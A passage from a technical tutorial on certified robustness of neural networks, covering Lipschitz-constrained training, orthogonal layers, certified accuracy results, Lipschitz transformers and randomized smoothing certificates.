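Verifiers can also contain errors. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for Vibecheck or for PyRAT, which came third. Running two independent verifiers on a safety-critical property is therefore a sensible precaution.

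### When to use each method

For checking one property in one input box, a direct verifier is usually the better choice if the network is small enough. It can allow for harmless changes, and when a property fails, it can return a counterexample for an expert to examine. When a Lipschitz certificate falls short of the required radius, it is unclear whether the network is not robust enough or the bound is too loose.

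A local Lipschitz constant is more useful than an output band when the size of the error matters. If a verifier proves an output band of 0.4 for sensor errors up to 1, the estimate may still move by 0.4 when the error is only 0.01. A local constant of 0.4 limits that movement to 0.004.

The choice of norm also affects how much an engineer has to prove. The robustness problems in the competition mostly use boxes. For images, a box that encloses an ℓ2 ball extends far beyond it at the corners, so a proof for the box has to cover far more inputs than the engineer needs. The spectral norm bounds in this section work with the ℓ2 ball directly.

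In many other cases, the choice of method depends on computing time. At 100 seconds per image, a verifier could take up to 11.6 days to check 10,000 test images on one machine. The local bound of Huang and colleagues needs only matrix-vector multiplications for each image. With a global bound, each new input requires only one run of the network and one division, so a vehicle could compute a certificate for every camera frame as it drives.

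## Training a network so that the bound is small

A global certificate takes little enough computation to be computed for every camera frame, but after ordinary training its radius is usually too small to be useful. Engineers get larger radii by controlling the Lipschitz constant during training, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Why ordinary training gives a large bound

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which falls as the softmax probability of the correct class rises. Enlarging all the scores can raise that probability. With two classes, a margin of 1 gives the correct class a probability of 73%, and a margin of 10 gives it 99.995%. Multiplying the last layer by 10 therefore lowers the loss on every correctly classified image. But it multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 10 and does not move the boundary between the classes, so the certified radius stays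 the same.

Brau and colleagues show the effect on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. ResNet-56, an ordinary 56-layer network, classifies it with a margin of 10.2, but this margin vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2·0.07) ≈ 103. For a 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is at most 1 whatever its trained weights, a margin of only about 0.34 certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image. The true difference in robustness may be larger, because the ordinary network is known to fail at 0.07, while 0.24 is only a lower bound for the 1-Lipschitz network.

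A network's output can change sharply with its input even before training. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, for a convolutional network with random weights and an input x with d coordinates, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm on the order of ‖x‖/√d is usually enough to change the network's answer. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of the image's norm, times a factor that depends on the architecture. The proof assumes a smooth activation, a fixed number of layers and layers that don't widen much.

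Ordinary training also does nothing to bring the norm product close to the true constant. As the toy network showed, the same function can have a large or a small norm product, depending on how the weights are distributed across its layers. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any chain of square matrices that multiply to the identity, the norm product is smallest exactly when it equals the true constant. Networks with activations have no such guarantee, but they usually have more parameters than they need, so training can often lower the product while hardly changing the function.

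*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) lists four CIFAR-10 classifiers that share an architecture of two convolutional and two dense layers.

| Version | Accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 325 |
| Adversarially trained | 70.5% | 632 |
| Adversarially trained, second version | 60.5% | 446 |
| Small constant | 62% | 0.99 |

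Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. The search can miss the worst change, so the method gives no guarantee. It also did not produce a small constant here. The last two networks are about equally accurate, but their constants differ by a factor of 450.

The choice of 1 is arbitrary. Dividing any network's scores by a bound on its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change. Fixing the constant at 1 during training helps because training can then no longer reduce the loss by scaling up the scores, and can increase the margin only by moving the class boundary away from the training examples.

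### Penalising steep layers

Most 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. All the singular values of such a matrix equal 1, so it neither stretches nor shrinks any vector. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty replaces W with

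W·(I + ½·(I − WᵀW)),

which changes each singular value s to 1.5·s − 0.5·s³. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

Training leaves time for only a few such steps after each update, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. If the largest singular value is 1.01 in each of 50 layers, the norm product is 1.64, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would overstate the radius by 64%. The engineer must therefore compute the norms after training and use their product.

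Kuang and colleagues penalise the norm product, K, by adding μ·K to the ordinary loss. They periodically multiply μ by K/L*, where L* is the target, so μ grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks once it is below. On handwritten digits, they compared this method with four others at ten targets between 10 and 100. Combined with a new activation that replaces each number x with the pair cos x and sin x, it reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten targets. But test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the choice made little practical difference on this easy task.

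### Building orthogonal layers

A parameterisation guarantees the constraint by computing the weights from other numbers that training can change freely. The Cayley transform is one example. Start with any square matrix θ and form A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Then use the weights

Q = (I − A)·(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so none of them equals −1. To check that Q is orthogonal, transpose it, which swaps the signs of A and gives Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹·(I + A). Hence

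QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹·(I + A)·(I − A)·(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

since the two middle factors can change places. For example, if θ has 0.5 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Both rows have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Gradient descent adjusts θ, and after training the engineer computes Q once and stores it.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because an orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution. A Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each matrix orthogonal. The layer then has to transform every image to frequencies and back, even after training.

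Other parameterisations settle for a norm of at most 1. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of the weight matrix by a number large enough to guarantee this. Convex potential layers (CPL) build the activation into a residual block:

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(W·x + b).

The block's Jacobian is I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀDW, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, its norm is at most 1, and so is the block's Lipschitz constant. The general rule for residual blocks, 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the inner layers, would only bound it by 3.

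### Optimising over orthogonal matrices

The optimiser can also keep each weight matrix W orthogonal at every step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this approach to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. It multiplies W by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A) computed from the gradient, whereas an ordinary gradient step would add a matrix to W and destroy its orthogonality. W stays orthogonal because the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

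Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, so for the smallest steps LipNeXt uses only I + A + ½A². Multiplying the transpose of this expression by the expression gives I + ¼A⁴. At the size limit LipNeXt sets for this approximation, each singular value is wrong by less than one part in a million. The error always makes the singular values larger, so it accumulates over many steps and would eventually make the certificate unsound. LipNeXt therefore replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

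Brau and colleagues know of no optimiser that does the same for convolution kernels. LipNeXt avoids the problem by moving some channels of the image one pixel left, right, up or down and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution of a single channel wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, which is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel, possibly with a change of sign, so LipNeXt loses less by using shifts than it may seem to.

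### Activations that preserve distance

Orthogonal weights preserve distances, but ReLU does not, because it sends all negative numbers to zero. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) shows that if every weight matrix in a ReLU network has a norm of at most 1 and the network's slope has magnitude 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear, so it can't compute the absolute value of x.

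A ReLU network usually computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two weight matrices each have norm √2, and dividing both by √2 to meet the norm limit of 1 changes the output to ½|x|. If the safety score is |x| − 1, the same scaling halves the score while the bound on the Lipschitz constant remains 1, so every certified radius halves as well.

Anil and colleagues solved this with GroupSort, an activation that divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of every small change. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin, and a network that uses it can compute the absolute value without rescaling. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a final layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Both layers have norm 1. Larger groups can represent some functions more compactly,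 but Anil and colleagues found that networks that sort a whole layer are often harder to train.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. When that share is one half, this is as expressive as MaxMin, because the larger and smaller of two numbers a and b are ½(a + b) ± ½|a − b|, and orthogonal matrices can compute the sums and differences.

### Losses that widen the margin

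A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, so the training loss has to favour larger ones. Certifying a radius r requires a margin greater than √2·r, which is about 0.2 for r = 36/255. A hinge loss penalises each example by the amount its margin falls short of this target. Another common method subtracts the target from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, so that score must be higher by the same amount to give the same loss.

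Cross-entropy also needs rescaled scores because the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network differ so little between classes. With two classes, a margin of 0.34 gives a probability of only 58%, so the loss still has a large gradient on an example that already has a useful radius. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability to 97%. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

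Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, include the certificate in the network's own output. Their method, GloRo, adds an extra class, ⊥, which means "not certified". For a network with Lipschitz constant L and a winning class y, the tutorial's version of its score is

F_⊥ = (highest score other than F_y) + √2·L·r.

Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and L = 1. For r = 0.5, F_⊥ is 1.2 + 0.71 = 1.91, so the first class still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. For r = 0.6, F_⊥ is 2.05, so the network returns ⊥.

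Since ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy on the extended list of scores penalises a correct prediction that lacks a certificate. L appears in the formula for ⊥'s score, so training also lowers the bound wherever the network is steeper than it needs to be. Leino and colleagues compute L by multiplying the norms of the layers, and found this bound far tighter on their networks than on standard ones. On handwritten digits, 63% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. The guarantee also depends on correct code, and other researchers later found faults in GloRo's implementation.

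Later losses focus on the examples where a wider margin matters. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, sets the offset according to the closest rival class instead of requiring the same margin over every rival. The loss for BRONet, a 2025 model, reduces the reward for margins already well above the target, so that training can widen the smaller ones.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz models on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at the stated ℓ2 radius.

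| Model | Parameters | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

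The best model depends on the radius an application needs. AOL has the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, but at a radius of 108/255 it beats every other model trained without extra images. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lowered it at the other two, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding training images generated by another model reversed the decline.

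ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes of photographs, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each of the two radii, so no single network achieves both sets of results.

| Model | Unaltered, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
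| BRONet, extra generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than the best BRONet's. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters but was trained without generated images. Its advantage is clearer at radius 1, where its certified accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than LiResNet's.

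These radii are small in physical terms. A radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour of one pixel. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image changes equally, the same radius covers a change of less than a tenth of a level in each value. A radius of 1 covers about two thirds of a level, which may still be too small for a camera whose noise affects every pixel.

*LiST* (2026) aims for well-calibrated confidence as well as robustness, and takes about 2,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 data to converge. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines random noise with a network whose constant is at most 2.

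### Whether the accuracy loss is unavoidable

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 80% accuracy, so a 1-Lipschitz network with 57% is much less accurate. The loss is smaller on easier tasks. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a Lipschitz penalty raised accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.12 percentage points and lowered it on CIFAR-10 by 2.66. That work measured robustness only with attacks, so these figures show how making a network smoother affects accuracy, but not how much accuracy a certified network loses.

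Robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that a locally smooth classifier is enough to classify well-separated data robustly. A simple construction shows that a global constant of 1 is enough too. Suppose examples of class A and class B are always at least 2r apart, and let

g(x) = ½·(distance from x to the nearest B − distance from x to the nearest A).

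When x moves, each distance changes by at most the length of the move, so g is 1-Lipschitz. At an example of class A, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r, so g is at least r. The classifier that chooses A when g is positive therefore gets every example right and certifies it at radius r. Leino and colleagues use a different construction to prove a related result, that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs on one network, there is another network that certifies the same inputs with its global constant.

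Neither argument shows that training will find a network that also works on new images. The function g assigns each image to the class of the most similar example, which works poorly on photographs. Leino and colleagues also caution that training may not easily find the networks in their theorem.

Part of the difficulty may be that networks are too small. The "law of robustness" by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke applies to networks that fit n noisy training examples, each with d coordinates, with an error below the noise level. Under certain conditions on the data and the weights, such a network with p parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n·d/p). A smooth fit therefore needs roughly n·d parameters, while about n are enough to fit the data without smoothness. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The law leaves out constant factors and concerns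 the training data, so it can't be used to predict how accurate a network of a given size will be on new images.

LipNeXt's certified accuracy improved more with width than with depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of each layer from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

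The constraint does not rule out any smooth function, at least when the network outputs a single score. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired, although Brau and colleagues warn that the proof uses ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for residual networks, which can use ReLU. Their blocks subtract a term, as convex potential layers do, which avoids the limit that Anil and colleagues found for plain ReLU networks. Whether a similar result holds for networks with several outputs, such as classifiers with a score for each class, is still an open question.

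Trained networks fall short of what these theorems allow. Kuang and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Six established designs, including GroupSort and convex potential layers, did about as well as or worse than principal component analysis, which is purely linear. The new design with cosines and sines reduced the error by 12% to 24%, so at least some of the earlier shortfall came from the designs rather than the 1-Lipschitz constraint.

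More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to certified robust accuracy. If that trend continued, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data. For adversarial training, which does not prove robustness, they cite a record of 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million generated images. Its developers' scaling law suggests that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around a billion times as much computation.

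Some of the present loss of accuracy therefore looks avoidable with better designs, larger networks and more data. The loss caused by overlapping or ambiguous classes will remain, and it grows with the radius an engineer requires.

### Why attention has no global constant

Language models and many recent image models are transformers. A transformer represents each piece of text or image as a vector, called a token, and its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens, so a change in one token can shift weight between vectors that are far apart.

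Two tokens that are single numbers are enough to show the problem. Let the output for the first token be the average of x₁ and x₂, with weights from the softmax of x₁·x₁ and x₁·x₂. At x₁ = 0 the two weights are equal, and the slope of the output with respect to x₁ is

½ + ¼·x₂².

The slope is 25.5 when x₂ is 10 and about 2,500 when x₂ is 100, so no finite constant bounds the slope for all inputs. If x₂ stays between −3 and 3, the slope at this point is at most 2.75. Limiting the size of the tokens therefore makes a finite bound possible. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, instead becomes very steep when the numbers in a token are almost equal, because it divides by their spread.

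Researchers have also changed the attention formula. Replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound grows with the length of the text. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract a small multiple of the weighted average from each token, much as a convex potential layer subtracts its inner term. If the tokens stay within a known range and the multiple is small enough, the layer is 1-Lipschitz with respect to the token being updated while the others stay fixed, however long the text is. Furuya and colleagues prove that the constant for changes to the other tokens is finite but not that it is small, and this constant matters when an attacker can alter the whole input.

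### Transformers with enforced bounds

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how well transformers perform when training limits the norm of every weight matrix. They used the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum norm. If weight decay first shrinks a matrix by a factor of 1 − λ·η and the update then adds at most η to its norm, the norm can't grow beyond 1/λ, where the two effects balance. They also tried capping the singular values after each step. They removed layer normalisation and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if the inner block does.

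A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, which may not have been well tuned. Results were much worse for a transformer with 145 million parameters on text from the internet.

| Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
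| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (baseline) | 39.4% |

The network that matched the baseline also trained on four times as much text. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large for any realistic margin to give a useful radius. The true constant is probably far smaller, because the network's largest activation on a large batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, but a certificate can use only the proven bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

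### Certificates for text

A distance between vectors is also a poor measure of changes to text, because a word can't be changed by a fraction such as 0.1. Brau and colleagues describe work by Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues that instead uses a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Once each layer has a bound in terms of this distance, a single run of the network is enough to calculate how many edits the prediction is certified to withstand. For example, if each edit can lower the margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.5 certifies the prediction against any two edits.

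A certificate for one edit may prove that a classifier's prediction stays the same when it should change. For example, inserting "not" into a film review is a single word edit that can reverse the review's meaning. Such certificates suit applications where the expected changes are misspellings or stray characters.

### A monotonic network at CERN

A 1-Lipschitz design is much easier to use when a network has only a few measured inputs. One such network is part of the trigger of LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The trigger decides in real time which particle collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and Mike Williams developed the network to recognise decays of particles that contain heavy quarks.

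The physicists wanted the score to be stable when detector conditions vary, and never to fall when certain inputs rise, such as the distance a particle travels before it decays. A Lipschitz bound provides both. If g is a network whose slope in each input is at most λ in absolute value, then

f(x) = g(x) + λ·x₁

has a slope between 0 and 2λ in x₁, so its score can never fall as x₁ rises. The designer can add the same term for every input that needs this property. Collins Aerospace had to verify monotonicity around individual test points of its bearing network, whereas this design guarantees it for all inputs before training begins.

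## Making any classifier smooth by adding noise

A 1-Lipschitz design requires control over training, and a norm product requires access to the weights. An engineer may have neither, such as when a supplier delivers a finished network. Even with both, a large transformer has no useful bound. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certificate that most later work uses.

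### Why a vote over noisy copies changes slowly

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function that returns a class. The smoothed classifier g returns the class c with the largest probability

p_c(x) = P( f(x + σZ) = c ),

where Z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each input, and σ sets the size of the noise.

These probabilities vary smoothly with the input, even where the base classifier's output jumps. Suppose f has one input, x, and returns "brake" above 0 and "continue" below it. The probability of "brake" is then Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is an S-shaped curve with a slope of at most 0.4/σ. Other base classifiers behave similarly, because the distributions of noisy copies before and after a small change in x mostly overlap.

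Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, express this as a Lipschitz bound. In a direction u of length 1, the slope of p_c is

(1/σ) · E[ (Z·u), counting only copies that f assigns to c ].

If the copies assigned to c have total probability p, this average is largest when those copies are the ones with the largest Z·u, which all lie on one side of a flat boundary. The average is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve, so the slope of p_c is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c))/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The chain rule multiplies these two slopes and the φ terms cancel, so Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f.

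The radius follows as it did for margins. Let A be the most probable class and B the runner-up. A change δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount, so A keeps its lead whenever

‖δ‖ < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone. For any change to the input longer than this radius, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B for which g gives a different answer.

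Transforming the probabilities by Φ⁻¹ nearly doubles the radius when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. The radius is then 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16, compared with 0.61 from applying the slope limit of 0.4/σ directly to the probabilities.

Smoothing is less useful for regression. If a network's output stays between 0 and M, the same argument shows that the slope of its average output is at most 0.4·M/σ. For an estimate of up to 1,000 hours and temperature noise of 0.5 °C, this bound is 800 hours per degree, but the earlier example required a bound of 4.

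### Sampling the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Choose σ.
2. Run the network on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate A.
3. Run it on a fresh, much larger batch, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A.
4. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, for example 99.9%.
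5. If the bound is above ½, return A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch must be fresh because the winning class's share of the first batch probably overstates its true probability. Step 5 assumes the worst case, in which every vote not cast for A goes to a single rival, so it understates the radius when those votes are spread across several classes. If p_A is 0.6 and no rival's probability exceeds 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.77σ, but step 5 gives only 0.25σ.

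Suppose σ = 0.5 and class A receives 99,100 of 100,000 votes. The lower bound on A's probability at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99, so the certified radius is 1.16. If A receives the same share of fewer votes, the radius shrinks to 1.12 with 10,000 votes and 1.00 with 1,000.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the true probability of A is p, the chance that all n votes go to A is pⁿ. The lower bound on p is the value at which this chance equals α, which is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8. A network that always returned the same class would be stable at any distance, yet this procedure would certify it only up to 3.8σ. The number of samples needed rises steeply with the radius to be certified.

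| Radius to certify | Unanimous votes needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |

Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER does not apply to smoothing, because smoothing estimates a proportion of votes rather than the steepest slope. If 100,000 samples all miss a region, that region almost certainly has too little probability to affect the vote much.

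### What can be wrong with the certificate

If the lower bound on p_A is correct, the theorem covers every change inside the radius, including the worst one an attacker could choose. But the lower bound can be too high if the classifier happens to return A for an unusually large share of the noise samples, and then the radius may be too large. The probability that the bound is too high is at most α for each certificate. This guarantee relies only on the randomness of the noise, so it also holds for unusual and hostile inputs, provided that an attacker cannot predict the noise.

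For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, α = 0.001 allows an average of up to 108 invalid certificates an hour. Hu and colleagues consider such an error rate unacceptable for security-critical applications and say that reducing it takes many more samples. But for a unanimous vote, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples it.

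Discarding some of the noisy copies can invalidate the certificate. For example, a programmer might keep only the copies on which the network is confident and use A's share of those. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a counterexample with one input and σ = 1. The network returns class 0 below zero and class 1 above it, and the filter keeps only copies below −1 or above 1. At x = −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which would certify a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Dividing by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, fixes this. The two classes then have probabilities of 0.184 and 0.136, and the full formula gives exactly 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also tested a published confidence filter and found real label changes inside the radii calculated from the remaining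 copies alone.

### The base network remains unproved

The certificate applies to the vote g, not to f. In the toy network, let f return "safe" when the score is positive and "failure" otherwise. At (2, −1) with σ = 1, the exact probability of "safe" is 85.4%, which certifies a radius of 1.05. But f returns "failure" at (1, −1), only 1 away, so the radius does not hold for f. It holds for g, which still returns "safe" at (1, −1) because f classifies about 53% of the noisy copies there as "safe".

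A smoothing certificate therefore protects a vehicle only if the vehicle runs the vote, rather than running the base network once per frame. The example also shows that g can return "safe" where f correctly detects a failure, so engineers need to test the vote's accuracy separately.

### Choosing σ and removing the noise

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while typical certified radii are around 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the network has been trained only on clean images. Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on noisy images. Salman and colleagues also trained on images altered to make the vote return the wrong class, which raised certified accuracy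 on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

If a network cannot be retrained, the engineer can put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and network together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model for this in 2022. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise at each noise level and generates images by removing noise in many steps. For smoothing, it runs only once, at the level that matches σ. If Ẑ is its estimate of the noise Z, the network receives x + σ(Z − Ẑ). Running all the steps would be slower and let errors accumulate.

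Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues found that the error left after denoising, σ(Z − Ẑ), still misleads classifiers (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). They fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen to make this error as damaging as possible. The table compares ImageNet results at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Method | Unaltered images | Certified at radius 1 |
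|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier not retrained | 73% | 54% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned | 76% | 59% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |
| LipNeXt, deterministic | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tried to certify only 100 images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Their lead over ordinary fine-tuning may be due to chance, but their lead over LipNeXt is too large to be explained that way. The gap between smoothing and LipNeXt is narrower on CIFAR-10. With extra training data, Salman and colleagues certified 81% of images at radius 0.25 and 63% at 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42.

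The best σ depends on the required radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion denoiser and a classifier that was not fine-tuned for the noise.

| σ | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

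The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the certifiable radius. With 10,000 samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

An engineer can't simply pick the best σ for each input, because the proof assumes the same σ at x and at x + δ. Sun and colleagues solve this by choosing σ with a second smoothed network and certifying that the choice stays the same nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice of σ and the radius for the classification. After fine-tuning, this system certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2. It covers a wide range of radii but does worse at 0.5 than a fixed σ of 0.25.

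### Thousands of evaluations for one decision

A deterministic global certificate needs one run of the network, while smoothing needs many. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image with 100,000 samples on a 2018 graphics card. Sun and colleagues report 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 samples, and 23 seconds for their own method. All of these are too slow to certify camera frames as a vehicle drives.

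Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer samples. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues obtained an ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close to identify the winner reliably, which happened on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions much more common. Near the edge of the certified radius, the top two classes may be almost tied, so a change too small to make g return the wrong class can still make the procedure abstain, and the vehicle needs a safe way to respond when it does.

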